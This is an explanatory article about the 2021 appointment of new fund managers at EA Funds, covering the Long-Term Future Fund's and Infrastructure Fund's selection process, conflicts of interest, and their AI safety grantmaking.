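# Jonas Vollmer's 2021 announcement of new fund managers at EA Funds

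## What was EA Funds, and what had changed before 2021?

EA Funds is a donation platform for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. On 23 March 2021, Jonas Vollmer, who headed EA Funds, and Sam Deere announced new committees for three of the platform's four funds in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). The appointments mattered to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, because one of the three funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), regularly made small grants to people entering the field, for example to fund a year of independent research or supplement a doctoral student's pay.

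### How a pooled fund works

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit registered in Britain and the United States, built EA Funds in early 2017 while taking part in the startup accelerator Y Combinator. They had noticed that people set up recurring donations and then seldom reviewed them. They also thought it wasteful for every donor to repeat the same research. CEA (2018) told donors that it wanted fewer, more expert people to make the decisions. Donors therefore picked a fund instead of a charity, and the fund's managers picked the recipients. Neither CEA nor the managers took a fee, according to EA Funds' *Does any money go to the Centre for Effective Altruism*; CEA covered the running costs.

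Of the four funds, one covers global health and another covers animal welfare. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funds work to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics, and to promote longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The EA Meta Fund, now called the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supports the effective altruism movement itself. It funds projects that help others in the movement find talent, money and knowledge, and groups that research which causes deserve priority.

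LTFF managers scored each application from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact, and the threshold for funding was an average of 2.5. In the fund's public question session in December 2020, Vollmer defended averaging because it lets a grant pass when one manager is very keen and the others are lukewarm, even if a majority vote would have rejected it. The committee's choices were formally recommendations, and CEA still had to run due-diligence checks on them, as the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) noted for its April 2019 round. Grantees later had to report how they had spent the money. The managers looked closely at past work when considering renewals, but they thought most grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation afterwards.

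The public record is the payout report, which lists the grants and often gives the investigating manager's reasoning. In its September 2020 report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) listed $60,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Oliver Habryka, the manager responsible, wrote that average views had roughly quintupled since the fund first supported Miles. Habryka would not have been surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through the channel. He also thought there was at least a 5% chance that the field's growth was currently harmful. The same report listed $75,000 for a research engineer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Adam Gleave, a fund manager who was also a graduate student there, took no part in the discussion or vote on that grant. Six of the eight grants in that regular cycle, and about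 three quarters of the money, went to work on AI.

### The volunteer committees

Until mid-2018, Nick Beckstead alone chose the grants for both the LTFF and the EA Community Fund, as the Meta Fund was then called. Beckstead also worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He was meant to use the two funds for grants he wanted to make but could not make there. He found fewer of these than he had expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own spending in the same areas grew quickly, and he thought extra hours were better spent on his main job. CEA admitted that it had put the platform aside in early 2018 and that its silence had led some in the community to doubt how it was running the funds.

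In autumn 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism replaced Beckstead with two teams of five, and kept him as an adviser to both. It expected the teams to put more total effort into each grant, publish fuller write-ups and find more projects through their combined contacts. It also wanted more people to gain grantmaking experience. The new teams would make grants on a fixed schedule, in November, February and June.

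| | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Meta Fund (EAIF from August 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu | Luke Ding (chair), Denise Melchin, Matt Wage, Alex Foster, Tara Mac Aulay |
| July 2019 | Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka, Zhu | Ding (chair), Melchin, Wage, Foster, Peter McIntyre |
| Late 2020 | Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal | Ding (chair), Melchin, Wage, Foster, McIntyre |

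The first departures came within a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) reported that Fallshaw was leaving the LTFF and Mac Aulay the Meta Fund, in Mac Aulay's case to concentrate on a startup. Mac Aulay's replacement, McIntyre, worked at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that was legally part of CEA. Because 80,000 Hours was also a potential grantee of the fund, he had to stay out of decisions on grants to either organisation. Zhu left the LTFF in early 2020. Wage then looked for people with a background in AI safety and strategy, and brought in Gleave, a doctoral student in technical AI safety, and Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Both became permanent after one trial round.

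When CEA announced the first committee, a commenter named Dunja asked what qualified its members to evaluate research grants. Fallshaw replied that he had selected them for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that they would consult outside experts where their own knowledge fell short. Dunja countered that only active researchers in a field can judge a research grant, because only they can tell whether the method is feasible and whether another team is already working on the problem. Enthusiasm for the topic, Dunja added, would not be enough to choose which vaccine research to fund. In practice the fund did rely on outside experts. In its November 2020 payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) listed $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on AI alignment, and Habryka admitted that he did not fully understand her research agenda and had relied mainly on references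 from researchers in the field. Adding Gleave and Bergal reduced the problem for AI grants, but it also made the committee lean further towards AI.

### The Meta Fund becomes the Infrastructure Fund

The Meta Fund changed its name twice before 2021. Its 2018 committee dropped "Community" because it did not expect to fund local groups, which CEA supported through a separate programme. Vollmer (2020) announced the second change, to the EA Infrastructure Fund, in *The EA meta fund is now the EA infrastructure fund* on 20 August 2020, seven months before the appointments of March 2021.

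The fund was renamed because of a trademark infringement claim. The committee chose "Infrastructure" after brainstorming and consulting other grantmakers and CEA staff, and Jonas Vollmer said the fund's scope and activities would not change. The committee also stayed the same, with Ding as chair, Foster, Melchin, Wage and McIntyre as managers, and Beckstead as adviser. The renaming therefore happened under the old committee and was separate from the later change of personnel and priorities.

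### Vollmer's arrival and the separation from CEA

Vollmer had advised the LTFF's committee since 2018, before he ran EA Funds. He said he started as Head of EA Funds in June 2020, while CEA said he was hired in July. By August he was considering active grantmaking, which means seeking out or helping to create projects instead of only judging applications. He also told donors that EA Funds might leave CEA's core management within six to twelve months.

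On 22 December 2020, Max Dalton, CEA's executive director, and Vollmer wrote that Vollmer had passed his probation that month and now answered to CEA's board instead of Dalton (MaxDalton and Jonas_, 2020, *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA*). CEA considered running too many unconnected projects one of its main past mistakes, and wanted to focus on the places where the community meets and talks. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity, left CEA's management in the same way.

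The separation was narrower than the word "independent" suggests. EA Funds remained part of the same legal entity as CEA, CEA's board kept oversight, and CEA's operations staff went on supporting the platform. Vollmer gained control of strategy and day-to-day decisions, along with the job of raising money for running costs from 2021. (The arrangement did not last: EA Funds later announced a merger with CEA.)

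That December, Dalton and Vollmer listed three possible models for the longer term: more small grants, probably with more active grantmaking; financial services such as low-cost donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor can direct gifts over time); or a website meant mainly to get more people to try effective giving. For the time being, they would stay with small committees making small, risky grants. They had also begun recruiting new fund managers and deciding which existing ones to reappoint.

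### Donors, applications and the shortage of time

In 2019, before Vollmer took over, donors complained that grants did not match what they had expected, especially at the LTFF, and that some were out of scope or poor. They also wanted more frequent updates on what their money had done and better handling of conflicts of interest. Vollmer agreed with some of the criticism. He said in the December question session that some of the LTFF's April 2019 grants had not been good, and recalled one case in which the fund may have mishandled a conflict of interest.

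EA Funds rewrote the fund pages, sent donors more frequent updates, clarified its conflict-of-interest policy and drafted guidelines for avoiding harmful grants. Some donors had expected the LTFF to support climate charities, so the platform added a separate climate fund. It also removed the default split of a donation among the funds, so that donors would support the LTFF only if they chose to. These changes made it clearer to donors what they were funding, but they did not alter the LTFF's preference for AI, which had surprised some donors and which the managers defended.

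In December, people still disagreed about how clearly donors understood that preference. An anonymous commenter objected that the fund's page made AI and pandemics sound like similar priorities, although the LTFF had made only a few grants on pandemics. Vollmer thought the page's first sentence, which named the two risks side by side, was explicit enough. He replied that the fund received few applications on pandemics and that giving them less prominence might reduce the number further, and he shared a spreadsheet of past grants. The commenter used it to classify the LTFF's grants and found that AI had received more than half of the money, about 19 times as much as pandemics, so a donor who read only the first sentence would have had a poor idea of where the money had gone. By the same commenter's count, Open Philanthropy spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity. Vollmer agreed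 with many of the commenter's points and wrote that EA Funds was working on several of them.

Satisfaction with the grantmaking, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 8.2 for both the global health and the animal welfare funds, 7.5 for the LTFF and 7.3 for the EAIF. The two funds Beckstead had once run were still the least popular. Willingness to recommend EA Funds as a whole had risen from 7.1 to 8.5 during the year, but the two figures are hard to compare because the later survey added "with interests similar to your own" to the question about recommending it to a friend or colleague. The wording matters especially for a longtermist fund. When donors rated the LTFF at 6.5 on the older kind of question, some low marks came from people who liked the fund but whose friends had no interest in longtermism.

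Donations to the four funds grew by 45% in 2020, to $6.5 million. The LTFF also received a record 114 applications in one round, up from a previous high of 91, after EA Funds had advertised more and approached promising applicants directly. Bergal put the usual number at around 50 a round in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In all of 2020, five people with other jobs read 211 applications and approved 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million.

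The number of applications to the LTFF had tripled since the previous round, but by the fund's own scores the number of good ones had only doubled. Gleave, comparing with the longer trend, put the rise in good applications at 20 to 50% and warned that scores from different rounds were not strictly comparable. On either estimate, a manager had to read more weak proposals to find each strong one. Small grants also take a lot of work to evaluate for their size, because an unknown applicant asking for $5,000 needs references and a judgement of the project, just as a large organisation does. Larger grants were hard to justify for a different reason, as Habryka doubted that the committee could follow an organisation's work closely enough to give it $500,000 a year.

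Adding people was not simple either. Gleave said the team had stayed small mainly because a larger group would be harder to coordinate, and he suggested splitting the committee in two, with one half for small grants and the other for large ones. He was most excited about active grantmaking, but that too was "bottlenecked on fund manager time". The LTFF could also have used more money. It held about $315,000, and its managers thought they could spend $2 million over the following year without lowering their standards. But more donations would not have shortened the queue of unread applications. In March 2021, EA Funds reported that by the end of 2020 all three committee-run funds had reached the limit of their managers' time, and several of those managers had already decided that they would probably leave soon to work on other projects.

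## Who was appointed in March 2021, and why?

In March 2021 the LTFF and the EAIF each had three regular managers, plus guests who joined for a round of grants. Asya Bergal became chairperson of the LTFF. Jonas Vollmer was interim chair of the EAIF, with only a consultative vote on grants, until Max Daniel took over in July.

| Fund | Member | Role | Work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Asya Bergal | Chairperson | Researcher at AI Impacts; had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy |
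| LTFF | Adam Gleave | Manager | Doctoral student in technical AI safety at Berkeley |
| LTFF | Oliver Habryka | Manager | Head of the online forum LessWrong |
| LTFF | Daniel Eth | Guest | Researcher on long-term risks |
| LTFF | Ozzie Gooen | Guest | Forecasting research at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute |
| LTFF | Evan Hubinger | Guest | AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
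| EAIF | Jonas Vollmer | Interim chairperson | Head of EA Funds |
| EAIF | Max Daniel | Manager | Project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| EAIF | Michelle Hutchinson | Manager | Assistant director of one-on-one advice at 80,000 Hours |
| EAIF | Buck Shlegeris | Manager | Movement building and research on emerging technologies; at MIRI until 2020 |
| EAIF | Ben Kuhn | Guest | The mobile-money company Wave |

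After the same process, the Animal Welfare Fund had six managers under Kieran Greig, while the global health fund stayed with the charity evaluator GiveWell.

### Two different kinds of change

The Long-Term Future Fund mainly changed its chair. Of the five managers who wrote up the grants in its November 2020 report, only Matt Wage, the previous chair, and Helen Toner left. Wage remained available as an adviser.

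The fund was about to approve three to four times as much money as in any of its last five rounds, so donors had reason to wonder whether the new team was less strict. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*, Bergal (2021) considered this possibility but argued against it. She had followed every application closely, had asked former members for advice on some of them, and thought the old team would have made similar decisions. The fund was approving more money mostly because it had received more applications. Bergal chaired the committee, so her opinion of it is weak evidence, but three of the five old members were still on it and could have noticed a change.

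By contrast, none of the EAIF's five managers was reappointed, although EA Funds had told donors in its November 2020 report to expect that some would leave and others would serve again. Luke Ding, the former chair, and Wage, who had sat on both committees, stayed on only as advisers. EA Funds did not publish which of the old managers had reapplied, so outsiders could not tell how many had left by choice.

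After the first round, Daniel wrote in the EAIF's payout report, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), that the biggest uncertainty in many decisions had been where to set the minimum standard for a grant. The committee had made 26 grants, but Daniel could imagine one reasonable strategy that would have led to a few more and another that would have led to fewer than five. In EA Funds' June question session, Hutchinson thought a new committee should fund some things, make predictions and see how they turned out. Unlike the LTFF's managers, who could compare an application with what they had funded before, the EAIF's managers had to work out their own standard.

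### The reasons EA Funds gave

The first concern was capacity. Applications rose again in March 2021, when the LTFF received 129 and the EAIF 79, but each committee now had three regular managers instead of five. EA Funds admitted that it still had more applications than its regular managers could handle, and it planned to appoint more people within months. In the meantime, it relied on guest managers and on managers giving more time to the work, for which they could now choose to be paid. The smaller teams rejected 33 LTFF applications and 21 EAIF applications at a first look and evaluated the rest.

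EA Funds also wanted to appoint good grantmakers who did not already control any money. It reasoned that the movement had too few people able to judge grants, so a committee place would do the most good if it went to someone without a large personal fortune or a programme officer's job at a foundation. The appointments fit this reasoning poorly. Lewis Bollard, one of the six managers of the Animal Welfare Fund, was the programme officer for farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, and Bergal was about to start work there too. Shlegeris said in the June session that he already knew funders who were "basically always happy to fund things that I want them to fund". He valued the post because it brought him applications he would not otherwise have seen, which is a good reason to have a committee but not the one EA Funds had given.

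Three other reasons concerned the rules of appointment. Managers had previously had no fixed terms, and EA Funds had chosen them case by case. According to *Changes to EA Funds management teams* (2019), the fund chairs and CEA agreed on that year's new members after consulting other managers and outside advisers. Fixed terms would let EA Funds review each manager's performance at intervals and bring in new people without constantly recruiting. A defined process would also give donors more reason to trust the choice of managers.

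Finally, EA Funds hoped that clear criteria for staying on would make managers more comfortable voicing opinions that EA Funds or CEA did not share. This could work for managers who had been unsure what might get them removed. But fixed terms also give managers who want to continue a reason to avoid annoying the people who will decide on their next application.

The remaining reason was active grantmaking. The managers were short of time, but EA Funds thought the LTFF and the EAIF were also short of good applications, and it wanted people who could help start projects or offer existing ones more money. For the EAIF, it also planned longer relationships with grantees, clearer priorities, and more money for small and medium-sized projects instead of established organisations.

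### How the selection worked

In December 2020, EA Funds opened applications for managers and chairs to nominated candidates only. It asked existing managers, trustees and other advisers for names, then sent the job description and application form to the people they suggested, who could also nominate others. Sixty-six new candidates applied, along with some of the existing managers.

The candidates then took work tests. Each evaluated a grant and wrote up ideas for active grantmaking, and those who wanted to chair a fund also wrote about its strategy. Candidates could submit existing work instead, for example from an earlier application to Open Philanthropy. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing whose it was. EA Funds looked into remaining doubts through interviews, formal and informal references, and internal discussion.

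Vollmer and three CEA trustees (Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Beckstead) made the final decisions. Members stepped aside from some discussions under a conflict-of-interest policy that EA Funds had not yet published. They gave most weight to the work samples and relevant experience, but also tried to put together teams with a range of backgrounds and views. New managers received two-year terms, with the March–April 2021 round as a trial, and could reapply at the end of the term.

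Vollmer and Deere said they had been uncertain about some of these choices. A strong candidate might do badly on a test because of an off day or an unfamiliar kind of task, while informal references could lead to picking people who thought like the decision-makers. They settled on a middle course and said they did not know whether it was right. Experience was also hard to weigh against availability, since the more experienced candidates usually had less time.

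They also found that some people who were very good at evaluating grants had below-average ideas for active grantmaking, or the reverse. The deciders gave slightly more weight to evaluation. That was sensible for committees with long queues of applications, but it did not fully favour active grantmaking, the skill EA Funds said it wanted more of. EA Funds planned to involve the best active grantmakers in other ways. It also postponed deciding which funds should exist, but told some candidates that they might suit a new one, such as a longtermist fund whose grants outsiders could understand more easily.

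### Why the process was private

EA Funds gave three arguments for keeping the process private. Managers control large sums and see sensitive information, and it is harder to check the judgement and trustworthiness of strangers. Managers with many contacts in a field do better, and EA Funds expected to hear of such people through its own contacts. A private search would also save everyone time.

EA Funds had some evidence for the second argument. Candidates recommended directly to EA Funds did substantially better on the anonymised tests, on average, than those recommended by other candidates or community members. EA Funds did not publish the size of the difference, and the comparison covered only people whom someone in the network had recommended. This gives some reason to expect complete outsiders to do worse on average, but a committee with three places needs only the best few applicants,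 and an open call might still have found one of them.

Brian Tan, a commenter, accepted the private process for regular managers but asked for a public form for future guests. Vollmer estimated in reply that EA Funds would choose about five guests, who would each work about 50 hours, or 250 hours in total. If 200 people each spent an hour on the form, applicants would spend 200 hours to improve the use of those 250, not counting the time staff would need to read the forms.

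Tan suggested a ten-minute form instead, with a longer application for the best 10 to 30 people. With Vollmer's 200 applicants, this would take 43 to 63 hours. Tan saw only a 5–10% chance of being as good as the guests EA Funds would otherwise choose, but thought that enough to justify an hour's work, partly because applying would also teach people whether grantmaking suited them. Vollmer agreed that the proposal could be a good idea once EA Funds had a faster and more reliable way to screen applications. He added that Tan would probably have come to EA Funds' attention anyway, because he knew some of Tan's work and several informal advisers had spoken to Tan. Applicants unknown to Vollmer and the advisers would not have had this advantage.

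Michael Aird, another commenter, thought organisations in the movement used private hiring rounds slightly too often. Aird was not confident of this, did not mean EA Funds in particular, and had formed the view after receiving several invitations to such rounds. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) later took Aird on as a guest manager.

### Guest managers

EA Funds wanted guests for three reasons. Guests would bring different views and ways of thinking to the committees, and could remain informal advisers afterwards. They would gain experience useful in other jobs. EA Funds could also try out people with less experience before offering them a regular place.

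The arrangement also took up some of the time that EA Funds was trying to save. The chair and staff had to choose and train each guest, and regular managers had to review the guests' recommendations before deciding. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the LTFF's payout report, describes the guests as working "under close supervision". The fund counted six managers when it reported the scores for one application, so the three guests had a real part in the decisions, scoring grants alongside the three regular members. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *July 2021* reports that the LTFF took on another guest, Luisa Rodriguez, for June and July.

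The announcement did not name the guests at first. EA Funds intended to publish their names in the payout reports in May. When Peter Hurford asked in the comments why their identities were secret, Habryka answered that he did not know either and offered to post the names the next day if nobody objected. Vollmer posted them less than an hour and a half after Hurford's question. He said the names had not been secret, but the list had changed several times during the round and was a bother to maintain, and he had not expected anyone to mind a two-month wait.

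The delay would have mattered more than Vollmer suggested, because guests came from the same small field as the applicants. Hubinger, for example, was spending about an hour a week mentoring Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher who applied in that round. EA Funds later disclosed that Hubinger took no part in the final discussion or vote on Shimi's grant. An applicant or donor who knew the guests' names in March could have asked about such connections before the committee decided.

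### Longtermists and AI specialists

An anonymous commenter objected that everyone connected with the EAIF seemed strongly committed to longtermism, although the fund paid for community building across the whole movement. EA Funds had already acknowledged the imbalance. It had received many more strong applications from longtermists than from "neartermists", who prioritize people and animals alive now or soon. Vollmer agreed that the fund should represent more views and said he wanted to add neartermists as regular managers. He pointed out that Kuhn worked on neartermist issues. EA Funds would still appoint people mostly on their performance in the selection process, whatever their philosophical views.

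Vollmer also disagreed with the commenter that the problem was a lack of "cause neutrality". He wrote that all the managers were impartial between causes, and that the issue was which viewpoints the committee represented. In its first payout report, the new committee said it tried to balance different worldviews "according to the degree they seem plausible to the committee". This gave neartermist donors little protection, because if the managers found longtermism more plausible than their donors did, they could apply the rule fairly and still favour longtermist projects. One guest, with no assurance of serving in the next round, could do little to change that.

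EA Funds acknowledged that most of the LTFF's managers specialised in AI or in macrostrategy, the study of which broad priorities matter most for the long-run future. It said it would ask outside experts about other risks and might appoint specialists in them, but it preferred generalists because each of those risks brought in few applications.

Aird welcomed the admission. He had been uneasy that the LTFF presented itself as broad while its managers, and apparently its grants, leaned towards AI. He thought AI deserved more attention from longtermists than any other single subject, but no more than half of the total. He wrote that ideally at least one manager would always spend half or more of their work on other longtermist priorities, such as pandemics, nuclear war or forecasting. He thought none of the three regular members did, but that Gooen, a guest manager, did, and perhaps Eth, another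 guest. Vollmer said he personally agreed and would use the comment in internal discussions.

A commenter called xccf made a broader case against relying on a small committee's judgement. Academic reviewers, who are often senior and judge finished work, have still rejected research that later won Nobel Prizes. The LTFF's managers were relatively junior, had less time and had to judge plans across a huge subject, so they might turn away unusual ideas and encourage applicants to imitate one another. Xccf would rather have funded anyone above a certain level of talent.

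Bergal replied that EA Funds had deliberately chosen managers with different views, and that the committee gave a lot of weight to one manager's strong enthusiasm. The committee had made many grants that at least one manager would not have made. She gave talent a lot of weight too, but feared that weak work would put capable people off a young field. By her account, an unusual project could get funded if it convinced one manager, but this would not help projects that would appeal only to someone outside the circles from which EA Funds had recruited all its managers.

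### Ties to Open Philanthropy

EA Funds disclosed Bergal's new job at Open Philanthropy and wrote that it expected the benefits of her holding both roles to outweigh the downsides. It did not say what the benefits or downsides were, and none of the commenters discussed the dual role.

A chair who worked at both could share what each knew about applicants and help the two organisations avoid duplicating work. But the LTFF was also useful as a second place to apply, and applicants whom Open Philanthropy had turned down might now find one of its employees leading the fund. Bergal would also have less time for the LTFF, even though EA Funds had listed stronger leadership among the improvements it expected there. The overlap was still smaller than when Beckstead was sole manager, since Bergal's colleagues also scored every serious application.

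Two of the four members of the committee that decided on the appointment, Beckstead and Zabel, worked at Open Philanthropy. The announcement identified them only as CEA trustees. EA Funds did not disclose which members had stepped aside from which decisions, so readers could not tell whether Beckstead or Zabel had helped choose a future colleague as chair.

Funding was another possible connection. In April 2021 a commenter asked Bergal why Open Philanthropy did not simply give the LTFF $1 million a year. Bergal answered that the fund would probably approach large institutional funders if it remained short of money, and that it had just applied to another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* lists a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to the EAIF in October 2021.

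## What did the new committees fund in AI safety?

A committee member could affect the LTFF's grants by investigating applications and by voting on them. For each application, one manager read it in detail, often interviewed the applicant or contacted references, and wrote a short assessment. The other managers read the assessment and added their own scores. Commenting on a post that EA Funds published for applicants before the March 2021 deadline, Bergal wrote that if any one manager was "really excited about an application, it generally gets funded".

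When scores are averaged, an enthusiastic manager has more influence in a small committee. In December 2020, a grant needed an average score of 2.5. If one manager gave the highest score, +5, the others needed to average only 1.25 in a committee of three, compared with 2 in a committee of six. An enthusiast therefore still needed mildly positive colleagues, and adding three guests made it slightly harder to reach the required average.

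Managers also chose which outside experts to consult. Bergal wrote that the funds had no minimum number. The managers might ask nobody in clear cases, but they had asked five or more experts in some difficult ones. Each manager trusted a somewhat different set of experts, so new managers could also change whose opinion of an AI researcher the committee heard.

### How much went to AI

The new Long-Term Future Fund committee received 129 applications in its first round and made 27 grants worth $1,650,795, including two outside the regular round. EA Funds expected another funder to reimburse up to $220,000 of this. The old committee's last round, in November 2020, had granted up to $355,000 to ten projects. The fund had also promised up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, for a doctorate comparing the development of human intelligence with that of advanced AI.

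The payout reports do not total the grants by subject, but they describe each grant in enough detail to classify it. The table counts a grant as AI-related if its stated purpose was research, study, teaching or organising in AI safety, governance or forecasting. This classification is not EA Funds' own, and a few grants could be counted as AI-related or not.

| LTFF round | Grants | Total | AI grants | Money for AI | AI share of money |
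|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | 12 | $381,900 | 44% |
| November 2020 | 10 | about $355,000 | 5 | $213,123 | 60% |
| November 2020, with Ngo | 11 | about $505,000 | 6 | $363,123 | 72% |
| Spring 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | 15 | $1,025,814 | 62% |
| July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | 10 | $713,445 | 73% |

AI's share did not clearly change when the new committee took over. The rise from 44% had already happened under the old one, and since then a single large grant could move the figure by ten points or more. In July, the LTFF paid $200,000 towards a forecasting tournament on existential risks, and another donor paid the remaining $372,000. If the LTFF had covered the whole cost, AI's share would have been 53%. In the spring, the hardest grant to classify was $80,000 for Logan Strohl to develop a method of inquiry for fields without an established theory. Oliver Habryka hoped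 the method would help alignment researchers, and counting the grant as AI would raise the share to 67%.

AI projects received just over $1 million in the spring, nearly three times the November 2020 total, even when that total includes Ngo's grant. Two grants, to Amon Elders and David Krueger, made up 44% of the spring total.

Pandemic work also received more than usual in the spring, with five grants worth $204,417. AI received about five times as much, compared with about 19 times as much in the earlier grants that a commenter had classified. But almost half of the pandemic money went to NOVID, a contact-tracing app, and the LTFF expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, to repay that money. None of the 18 grants in July was mainly about pandemics.

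### The reasoning behind the grants

Four of the six managers gave the maximum score to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who received $35,000. A fifth gave a lower score and the sixth did not vote. Wentworth wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that human concepts follow patterns in the world so closely that a trained AI model would probably form similar concepts. He had argued that this gave AI systems a real chance of being aligned with human aims by default.

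Evan Hubinger, who investigated the application, found the work exciting but did not expect it to change his mind much about that larger claim. He would have supported Wentworth anyway, because he thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure" so they could follow ideas others found unpromising. He also cited the enthusiasm of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, his colleagues at MIRI, whose support was informed but not very independent.

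Adam Gleave investigated the two largest grants. Krueger, who had just joined the Cambridge faculty, received $200,000 for doctoral students and computing equipment at a new AI safety lab. Gleave thought only one academic lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. He estimated that students trained in such a lab would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their ideas after graduation. A lab at a leading university could also interest AI researchers with no connection to effective altruism.

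Krueger could spend the money freely, so he might support a student the LTFF would have turned down. Gleave accepted this because Krueger had good reason to choose well and needed to make offers quickly. Gleave was less sure how long the lab would fill a gap, since more senior safety researchers were looking for faculty jobs and supervision might soon stop being scarce. He thought the grant "(barely)" passed on its short-term benefits alone. To share the cost, the LTFF also arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any support the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided to give Krueger.

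Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science. Gleave was often reluctant to fund doctorates because most strong candidates can get money from a university, a government or their supervisor, so LTFF applicants are disproportionately people whom other funders have rejected. He was less concerned about this with Elders, who was ineligible for most British funding and had offers from five universities, including Oxford and Cambridge. He worried most that Elders might end up working on topics irrelevant to the long-term future. Elders's grant was seven times the size of Wentworth's, although Wentworth had near-unanimous top scores. The amounts depended on what each plan cost, so a larger grant did not necessarily mean that the managers rated the applicant more highly.

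Gleave roughly estimated the price of extra research time when assessing a smaller grant, $41,869 over two years for an Oxford doctoral student with a stipend of about $21,000 a year. The student planned to spend it on things like home office equipment, a cleaning service and meal replacements. Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, or $50 to $200 an hour over about 50 working weeks. He would be very excited to buy a typical junior AI safety researcher's time at $50 an hour, would weakly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200.

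Across the range of the student's likely cost, the grant could thus be anything from excellent to doubtful value. Gleave added that he might pay four times more or less depending on the person, which matters as much as the estimate of hours. He would also pay slightly more for existing researchers, because he would rather have ten people each producing 1.1 units of research than eleven each producing one. A larger field has to spend more time on communication. He saw about a 25% chance that the student would not move to directly relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant.

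Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research after a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing. Gleave liked Shimi's review of research on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. But Gleave set a high standard for long periods of independent work, because he thought few people were productive alone. He made an exception partly because the pandemic had made it hard for Shimi to find a position, and partly because Hubinger, who had no vote on the grant, was mentoring him.

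Such connections were common. Managers stepped aside from five of the 27 spring grants. For a $5,280 grant to Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, two of the three regular managers did so. Gleave took no part in the vote on research engineers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a student, but the committee had asked him early on about the engineers' work. Excluding him completely would have left the committee without one of the few people who had seen that work.

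In July, Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF had granted $177,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI to help it start again as an independent nonprofit. The centre had been part of Oxford University, but its leader, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior job at DeepMind and could no longer run it there. It had asked for $257,000, and another funder paid the rest. The money was for legal costs, three months' pay for Markus Anderljung, who was setting up the nonprofit, and salaries for its first two employees.

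Bergal thought the centre had done most of its good by training people who went on to do useful work there and elsewhere. She worried that it would attract fewer such people without Oxford's name, but hoped its reputation and remaining links to the university would make up for this. Bergal now worked at Open Philanthropy, and she noted in her assessments that an LTFF grant did not make support from her employer any more or less likely.

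### The Infrastructure Fund's first round

The new EAIF committee made 26 grants totaling $1,221,178, none mainly for AI safety. Most of the money went to student groups, national groups, books, videos and research on effective altruism. EA Funds said the EAIF considered longtermist projects if they built infrastructure, covered several causes or came from applicants who had chosen the EAIF over the LTFF.

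Two grants were closely related to AI safety. Rational Animations, a new YouTube channel, received $30,000. Buck Shlegeris supported it largely because he thought Robert Miles's channel had introduced many people to AI safety and deepened the interest of others. He thought the new channel's videos were much less well made than Miles's and that it would most likely never produce much strong material, but that its creators would still learn to make videos. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 to connect British policymakers with researchers on extreme risks. Michelle Hutchinson worried that such research might not yield enough specific policies to recommend. Together the two grants made up 11% of the round. The student groups might also lead people into AI safety, but that was not the managers' main reason for funding them.

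The EAIF was also less selective than the LTFF, accepting 45% of the applications that passed its first look, compared with 28% at the LTFF. Vollmer said it had received twice as many applications as in the previous round and approved three times as many grants. He believed the quality of the grants had stayed the same or risen. He may be right, but the committee had no settled minimum standard and was approving a larger share of applications than its predecessor, so donors to the EAIF had more reason to doubt this than donors to the LTFF.

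### Did the LTFF lower its standards?

Bergal attributed the LTFF's growth mainly to a larger number of applications, but also to larger requests. The average request had risen from about $50,000 in April 2019 to about $80,000. Some people proposed larger or longer projects, and individuals asked for markedly higher salaries. She expected the committee to work on a more consistent salary policy before the next round.

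For comparison, Bergal wrote that the fund had accepted 13 of 91 applications, or 14%, in April 2019. But the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants, which makes the rate 23%. She may have taken the 13 from the following round, since the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) gives the number of grantees as 13. The mistake weakened her own case, because she thought the fund was about to accept a slightly larger share of applicants than in April 2019, when it actually accepted a slightly smaller one, about 20%.

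April 2019 was a lenient standard, however, because Vollmer thought some of that round's grants had been poor. The LTFF accepted 16% of applications in 2020. Larger grants also contributed more to the growth than Bergal's explanation suggests. Compared with April 2019, the number of grants rose by 29% and the average grant by 47%. The number of grants accounted for most of the growth only in comparison with November 2020.

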